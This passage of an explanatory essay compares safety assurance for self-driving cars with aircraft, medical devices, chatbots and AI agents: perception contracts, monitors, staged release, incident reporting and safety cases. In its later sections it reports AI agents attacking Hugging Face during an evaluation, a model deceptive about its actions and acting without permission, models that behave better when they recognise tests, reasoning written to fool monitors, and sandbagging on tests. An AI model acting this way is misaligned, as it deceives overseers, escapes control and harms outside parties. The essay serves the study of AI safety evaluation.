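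A network can't count the pedestrians it misses, so people would have to review a sample of the recordings to estimate the miss rate. The company also has to decide before release what miss rate will make it withdraw the software, because after release it has a strong reason to explain away a bad result.

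## Which methods transfer to other machine-learning systems

Aircraft, medical devices, chatbots and software agents also rely on learned networks that nobody can check against a full specification. Developers have tried some of the methods used for cars on each of them. To compare the methods, suppose a hospital takes 200 chest X-rays a day, and four of them show something urgent, such as a collapsed lung. Radiologists usually get to a scan after about four hours and spend five minutes on it. The hospital installs a network that moves scans it classifies as urgent to the front of the queue. It flags 95% of the urgent scans and 10% of the others. On average, that means 3.8 correct flags and 19.6 false ones a day, and one missed urgent scan every five days.

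### Perception contracts for aircraft and drones

A perception contract limits the error in a network's estimates so that the controller using them keeps the system safe. To use one, engineers need estimates whose true values can be measured, a model of how the system moves, and a definition of its safe states. Aircraft meet these conditions. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies a prototype that lands an aircraft by camera at airports without expensive instrument landing equipment. A network finds known points on the runway in each image, and a geometric program calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The aircraft starts its approach 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres, and must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway or break off the landing.

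Earlier contracts took the range of weather and light as given. Li and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the conditions in which the proof succeeds. It runs the perception software on tens of thousands of simulated images and fits a formula for the typical estimate at each position, along with a radius that contains a chosen share of the estimates. It then calculates every path the aircraft could take if each estimate fell anywhere within that radius. If some of these paths leave the boxes, the program discards the light conditions with the largest errors, divides the starting positions into smaller groups and tries again. It stops when all remaining paths are safe, or when it finds starting positions from which every path leaves the boxes.

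The number of images depends on how precisely the engineers want to know the share of acceptable estimates. To be sure, with probability 1 − δ, that the true share is at most ε below the measured one, they need

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

images. For δ = 0.1% and ε = 1%, this is about 34,500, and a margin of 0.1% would take a hundred times as many. Strictly, the formula holds only for a contract fixed in advance, whereas Li and colleagues fitted theirs to the same images.

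Their second study concerned a small drone that flies through a sequence of gates in a photorealistic simulation of their laboratory. Its software estimates the drone's position by checking which of many candidate positions best match the camera image.

| | Aircraft landing | Drone racing |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions varied | Brightness, angle of the sun | Brightness, fog |
| Rounds of refinement | 12 | 23 |
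| Sampled estimates within the contract | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Estimates within the contract during simulated flights | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe flights in accepted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe flights in rejected conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The program separated safe conditions from unsafe ones well. On a scale where normal brightness is 1.0, it rejected most conditions below 0.6 or above 1.15. Less obviously, it also rejected some with nearly normal brightness, because sun at 14 to 23 degrees to the runway caused too much glare for the network to find the points. In dim light, sun at those angles made landing possible.

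As in the lane-keeping study, the proof covers only drives or flights in which every estimate lies within the contract. Each simulated landing used about 1,000 estimates, and on average 14 of them fell outside the contract. The evidence that such flights are safe therefore comes from the simulations, and 30 landings without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 10%. The result also depends on where the approach begins. When Li and colleagues widened the range of starting heights from 4 to 40 metres, the program found a region from which all 30 simulated landings failed.

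Sun and colleagues tested their reverse contract on a physical drone. For each estimate of the landing pad's position, the contract returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. If the ellipsoid is too large to fit in a target box 10 centimetres wide and 5 high, the drone moves and measures again. The drone shut off its motors inside the box in all ten attempts, compared with one in ten when it acted on its first estimate.

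They then delayed the camera images by storing more of them in a buffer. Increasing the buffer from one image to five raised the share of misses from 0.19% to 11.05%, although the added delay should be less than a tenth of a second at 60 images a second. A contract is therefore valid only for the exact hardware and settings used to collect its data, and engineers have to measure it again after even a small change.

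Related studies have applied contracts to drones flying in formation. Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues studied an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway and calculated the weakest assumption about the network under which the rest of the system stays safe. They calculated this assumption without examining the network, so it still applies if engineers replace the network.

The method helps less with the chest scans. Suppose radiologists must finish reading every urgent scan within 30 minutes. At five minutes a scan, an urgent scan can have at most five others ahead of it, which limits how many false flags the network may raise in a short time. But a missed scan waits four hours, so there is no similar margin for misses. A patient also usually has only one scan, so the network can't correct a bad estimate from a new image a fraction of a second later, as it can in a landing aircraft. The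 contract is then little more than a maximum miss rate. For a chatbot, there is usually no single true answer to compare with, and nobody has a reliable model of what readers do with a reply.

### Stating where a system may operate

An operational design domain defines the conditions testers have to cover. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses the same term in its 2024 guidance on machine learning and asks developers to define the domain of each learned component, show that their data cover it, and check during operation that inputs stay inside it. The landing study shows that separate limits for each condition may not be enough, because a domain that allowed any brightness from 0.6 to 1.15 and any angle of the sun would include the glare.

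In medicine, a device's authorised use serves the same purpose. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting them. In a study of 900 patients at ten clinics, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those without. Clinics may use it for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, but not, for example, for pregnant patients or people who have had laser treatment in the eye. Staff can check these conditions by asking the patient, whereas a car has to recognise fog with the same sensors that the fog impairs.

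The chest-scan network's domain might be frontal X-rays of adults from two types of scanner. The image file records the patient's age and the scanner, so a simple program could reject a child's scan. But hospitals also differ in ways that such a definition doesn't cover. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues tested networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and in three of five comparisons the networks did worse on scans from other hospitals. A network could identify which hospital system a scan came from more than 99.9% of the time. Pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at another, so recognising the hospital helped a network predict pneumonia in training but not elsewhere. A hospital therefore has to test the network on its own scans, even if they fall within the stated domain.

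General-purpose language models have no comparable boundary, because their users decide how to use them. A columnist writes in Semafor's *View* that there is little expectation that a model can truly be certified as "safe", because people use the technology in every industry.

Developers can instead restrict what a model can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes running models in training on isolated virtual machines without live internet access, and having teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out. This boundary is easy to state and test, but it can fail. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. Restricting access also does not make a chatbot's medical advice correct.

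### Testing agents in working environments

Asking a language model a fixed list of questions resembles an open-loop test. A software agent that books flights or repairs code works in a closed loop, because each action changes what it finds next. In τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark from Sierra, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes entries in a database while following a company's rules. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. The agent repeats each task several times, since one success may be luck. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, it succeeds in all of eight attempts only 43% of the time. The best agent in the original study solved fewer than half the tasks, and in the retail tasks it succeeded in all eight attempts less than a quarter of the time. Those models are long outdated, but the difference between succeeding once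 and succeeding reliably still matters for newer ones.

Even good closed-loop tests contain only the situations their designers thought of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. As with Uber's new simulation of the Tempe crash, passing a test built from a known failure is poor evidence that the system will avoid a different one.

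According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A model might refuse a harmful request at first but comply after the user gradually changes the context. Testing for this requires a simulated user, usually another language model, which may be more cooperative or less inventive than a real person. Car testers have a similar problem with simulated drivers.

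The hospital would probably start with an open-loop test, in which it runs the network silently and compares its flags with the radiologists' reports. This measures the miss rate, but not how the flags affect the queue or the way radiologists read scans. In live use, about one flagged scan an hour jumps ahead of the others. An urgent scan that the network misses therefore has about four scans move ahead of it during its four-hour wait, which adds 20 minutes. Radiologists might also look less carefully at scans without a flag.

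### Checks on outputs and actions

The Simplex arrangement, in which a simple checker can overrule a complex controller, needs a definition of "unsafe" that a small program can apply. An automated insulin pump can block any dose above a fixed limit, regardless of how its software calculated it. A permission system can likewise stop a software agent from deleting files, making payments or opening network connections.

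Nobody can write such a rule for open-ended text. The same paragraph about chemistry may belong in a student's homework or in instructions for a weapon, so the checker is usually another language model and may make the same mistakes as the first. Checks work better when the forbidden category is narrow, unlike "bad advice". In 2025, Anthropic reported training classifiers to recognise requests for help with chemical and similar weapons. In a test with 10,000 generated attacks, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4% and increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points.

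For agents, a monitor can watch the sequence of actions. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training runs recommend live monitoring with high recall, meaning the monitor should miss very few harmful actions. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* (The Indian Express), OpenAI also wants the system to alert a person on duty and pause the affected run automatically.

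A monitor with high recall usually raises many false alarms. Suppose one run in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor stops 95% of these runs but also 1% of the harmless ones. In a million runs, it would stop 95 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. A car that braked hard this often would be dangerous, but pausing a software task usually hurts nobody, so runtime monitoring is more practical for many software agents than for cars. One exception is an agent halfway through moving a database, because a sudden stop could leave the database unusable.

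A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning is useful only as long as the reasoning shows what the model is about to do. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI therefore wants to hide this reasoning from the automated graders used in training. Otherwise, the model could learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while still cheating. Engineers of self-driving cars would face the same problem if they trained a planner until its checker stopped flagging its plans.

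The hospital could add a check for blurred or unfamiliar images and send any scan that fails it to the front of the queue. If 5% of scans failed, radiologists would have ten more to read early each day. Moving a scan forward is safe for that patient but delays everyone else. The check would also miss an ordinary, sharp image that the network misreads.

### Units of exposure, staged release and incident reports

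Crash statistics work because crashes are easy to recognise and miles are easy to count. For a diagnostic tool, the best equivalent of a mile is a patient who has the condition. To show that the invented chest-scan network misses fewer than 1% of urgent scans, it would have to read about 300 urgent scans in a row without a miss. One hospital collects that many in 75 days, and ten hospitals in about a week. The network misses 5%, so it would fail this test quickly. The hospital can count misses because a radiologist eventually reads every scan. If the hospital later let the network clear normal scans on its own, the hospital would lose this check.

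Hospital records also let outsiders test systems already in use. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used sepsis warning system from the software company Epic on records from 38,455 hospital stays. The system raised an alarm for 18% of the patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Outsiders can't test a chatbot this way unless its developer gives them access to conversations.

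A chatbot's failures could be counted per message, conversation or week of use, as a car's are counted per mile, but these units are too broad for measuring rare dangers. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the chatbot responded badly to one in 1,000 of them, this would affect 1,200 people a week but only 0.00015% of all users. A useful rate therefore has to be measured per encounter with a particular hazard, such as per stopped school bus for Waymo. Harm from a chatbot is also harder to observe than a crash, because it usually happens after the conversation ends, and the company may never hear of it.

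Staged release is easier to transfer. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. In September 2026, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was more deceptive about its own actions than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. The stages worked because the problems appeared in internal tests. They are less suited to problems that depend on who uses the model, since employees don't use it the way criminals or teenagers do. Developers also cannot recall a model once they have published its weights.

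Mandatory incident reporting needs a definition of an incident and someone obliged to report it. In the United States, medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. The FDA warns against calculating rates from these reports because it does not know how often people used each device. Incident reports for cars have the same problem when mileage is missing.

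Reporting duties for general-purpose AI are newer and leave gaps. Huijts notes in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report incidents, but generally doesn't cover internal research models or tests before release. Incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal evaluation, could therefore be exempt from reporting. In the United States, Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could win large majorities in both houses, although he is less sure of this than of support for some other measures.

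### Safety cases in hospitals and AI companies

In England, manufacturers of health software for the National Health Service already have to write a clinical safety case. In 2022, researchers from Imperial College London and the University of York broadly followed AMLAS, the method behind SMIRK's safety case, to assess AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The team defined four hazards with help from medical experts and checked the recommendations against past patient records. For three of the hazards, AI Clinician recommended hazardous treatment less often than doctors had given it, and for the fourth there was no clear difference. The team then changed its training to penalise hazardous recommendations, which made it safer without reducing its measured performance. But the test was open-loop: no patient received the recommended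 doses, so the records could not show how patients would have responded.

A safety case for the chest-scan network could claim that urgent patients as a whole wait less than they did before and that no group of them waits much longer, with evidence from the silent test, the live trial and the running count of misses. It could not claim that radiologists read every urgent scan within 30 minutes, because the network misses 5% of them. The claim about groups is open to doubt, because Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in 2020 that a network for detecting collapsed lungs did much worse on patients without a chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so the network was weakest on untreated patients, who needed it most. An overall miss rate hides this problem, just as SMIRK's overall figures hid the construction worker.

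*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four types of top-level argument for the safety of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that their controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers vouch for its safety. The inability argument is the simplest, but it relies on tests of what the model can do. In hypothetical safety cases from 2024, Anthropic considered a model whose developers can no longer rule out that it deliberately does badly on such tests, a problem that doesn't arise when testing a car's brakes.

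OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.) The technical guidelines cover reviews of the training data, penalties for cheating, containment and monitoring. OpenAI also recommends storing records of agents' actions so that nobody, including the agents, can alter them. Before a run, staff should write down why it might go wrong, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should approve the run. After an incident, the company should investigate the cause and publish what it found.

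These guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model. They are closer to a list of good practices than to a safety case, which would state a claim, such as "no agent in this run can reach an outside system", and show why the evidence is sufficient. OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability adds new complexity. By November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

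The written reasons for failure resemble the defeaters in Assurance 2.0 and have the same weakness if only the developer's staff write them. As another improvement, thezvi suggests counting a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Like the paths that a car's validation layer rejects, such attempts would reveal a worsening model sooner than successes would, because they are more common.

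### Missing baselines, deliberate misuse and models that recognise tests

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers, though the result varies considerably with the choice of baseline. Developers can compare the chest-scan network with radiologists, who sometimes disagree about the same image. The alternative to a legal-advice chatbot might be a lawyer, a web search or no advice at all. A chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time could be better than two of these and worse than the third. A developer who wants to claim that a system's risk is acceptable therefore has to choose a comparison first, and people can reasonably object to any choice.

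Crash rates describe hazards that arise by chance, whereas someone deliberately misusing a model searches for inputs that get past its safeguards. If one attempt in 10,000 gets past them, an ordinary user will almost never do so by accident, but a program that makes 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then publish the method for thousands of others to use. A 4.4% success rate for attacks is therefore a large improvement over 86%, but it is still not low in absolute terms. Someone could also attack a self-driving car, for example with a misleading sign, but they would have to do so on a road, usually one car at a time.

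The hardest difference to deal with is that some models recognise when someone is testing them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported on a training run that made this more common. The model's written reasoning indicated that it was probably in a test in 2% of test cases before the run and 20.6% after it. They also presented evidence that this awareness affected behaviour, as models took fewer hidden, forbidden actions when they believed they were in a test than when they did not.

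A simple calculation shows how this can distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of cases but never when it recognises a test, which happens in a fraction a of the test cases. The measured rate is then

$$p_{measured} = (1-a)\,p.$$

If a rises from 2% to 20.6%, the measured rate falls by 19%, even though the model is just as dangerous. The true distortion could be larger, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and may do so most often in the scenarios designed to tempt it.

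Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known case of this kind. In 2015, American regulators found that the cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust gases on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a language model can learn to recognise tests and change its behaviour as a side effect of training. A driving network may also behave differently in a simulator, but there is no evidence that it does so because it expects an assessment.

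Measuring behaviour in real use helps with language models too. OpenAI says it now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings. Its training guidelines also recommend tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds above which a training run cannot continue. These thresholds are useful only if the measurement includes cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't write that down.

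### Supporters and sceptics

The disagreement over safety cases for frontier AI is more about what a finished case would prove than whether developers should write one. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) support using safety cases but criticise the attempts so far. They are safety and law researchers at the University of York, the home of AMLAS, and they want frontier developers to learn from industries that have written safety cases for decades. AI companies could also learn from those industries' failures, such as those examined in the Nimrod review.

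thezvi thinks that carrying out all of OpenAI's guidelines would be far better than current practice, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. One of his concerns is that the guidelines depend on listing the remaining risks, and a list can leave something out. Car engineers face that objection as well. They can partly answer it by counting new types of situation on the road, because a new type rarely injures many people at once. The Semafor columnist notes that people made aviation safe over decades by learning from accidents, and that those who fear losing control of AI altogether believe nobody could afford to learn about it that way. If they are right, exposure counts and incident reports can provide evidence about everyday harms but not about the one that worries them most.

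Another objection comes from *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), which criticised AI companies for setting quantitative thresholds without rigorous justification and for relying on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The criticism of thresholds also applies to SMIRK's borrowed limit of 93%, but Borg and colleagues could at least check that limit in a simulator. Developers of a general-purpose model would first have to show how a test score relates to the harm they want to prevent.
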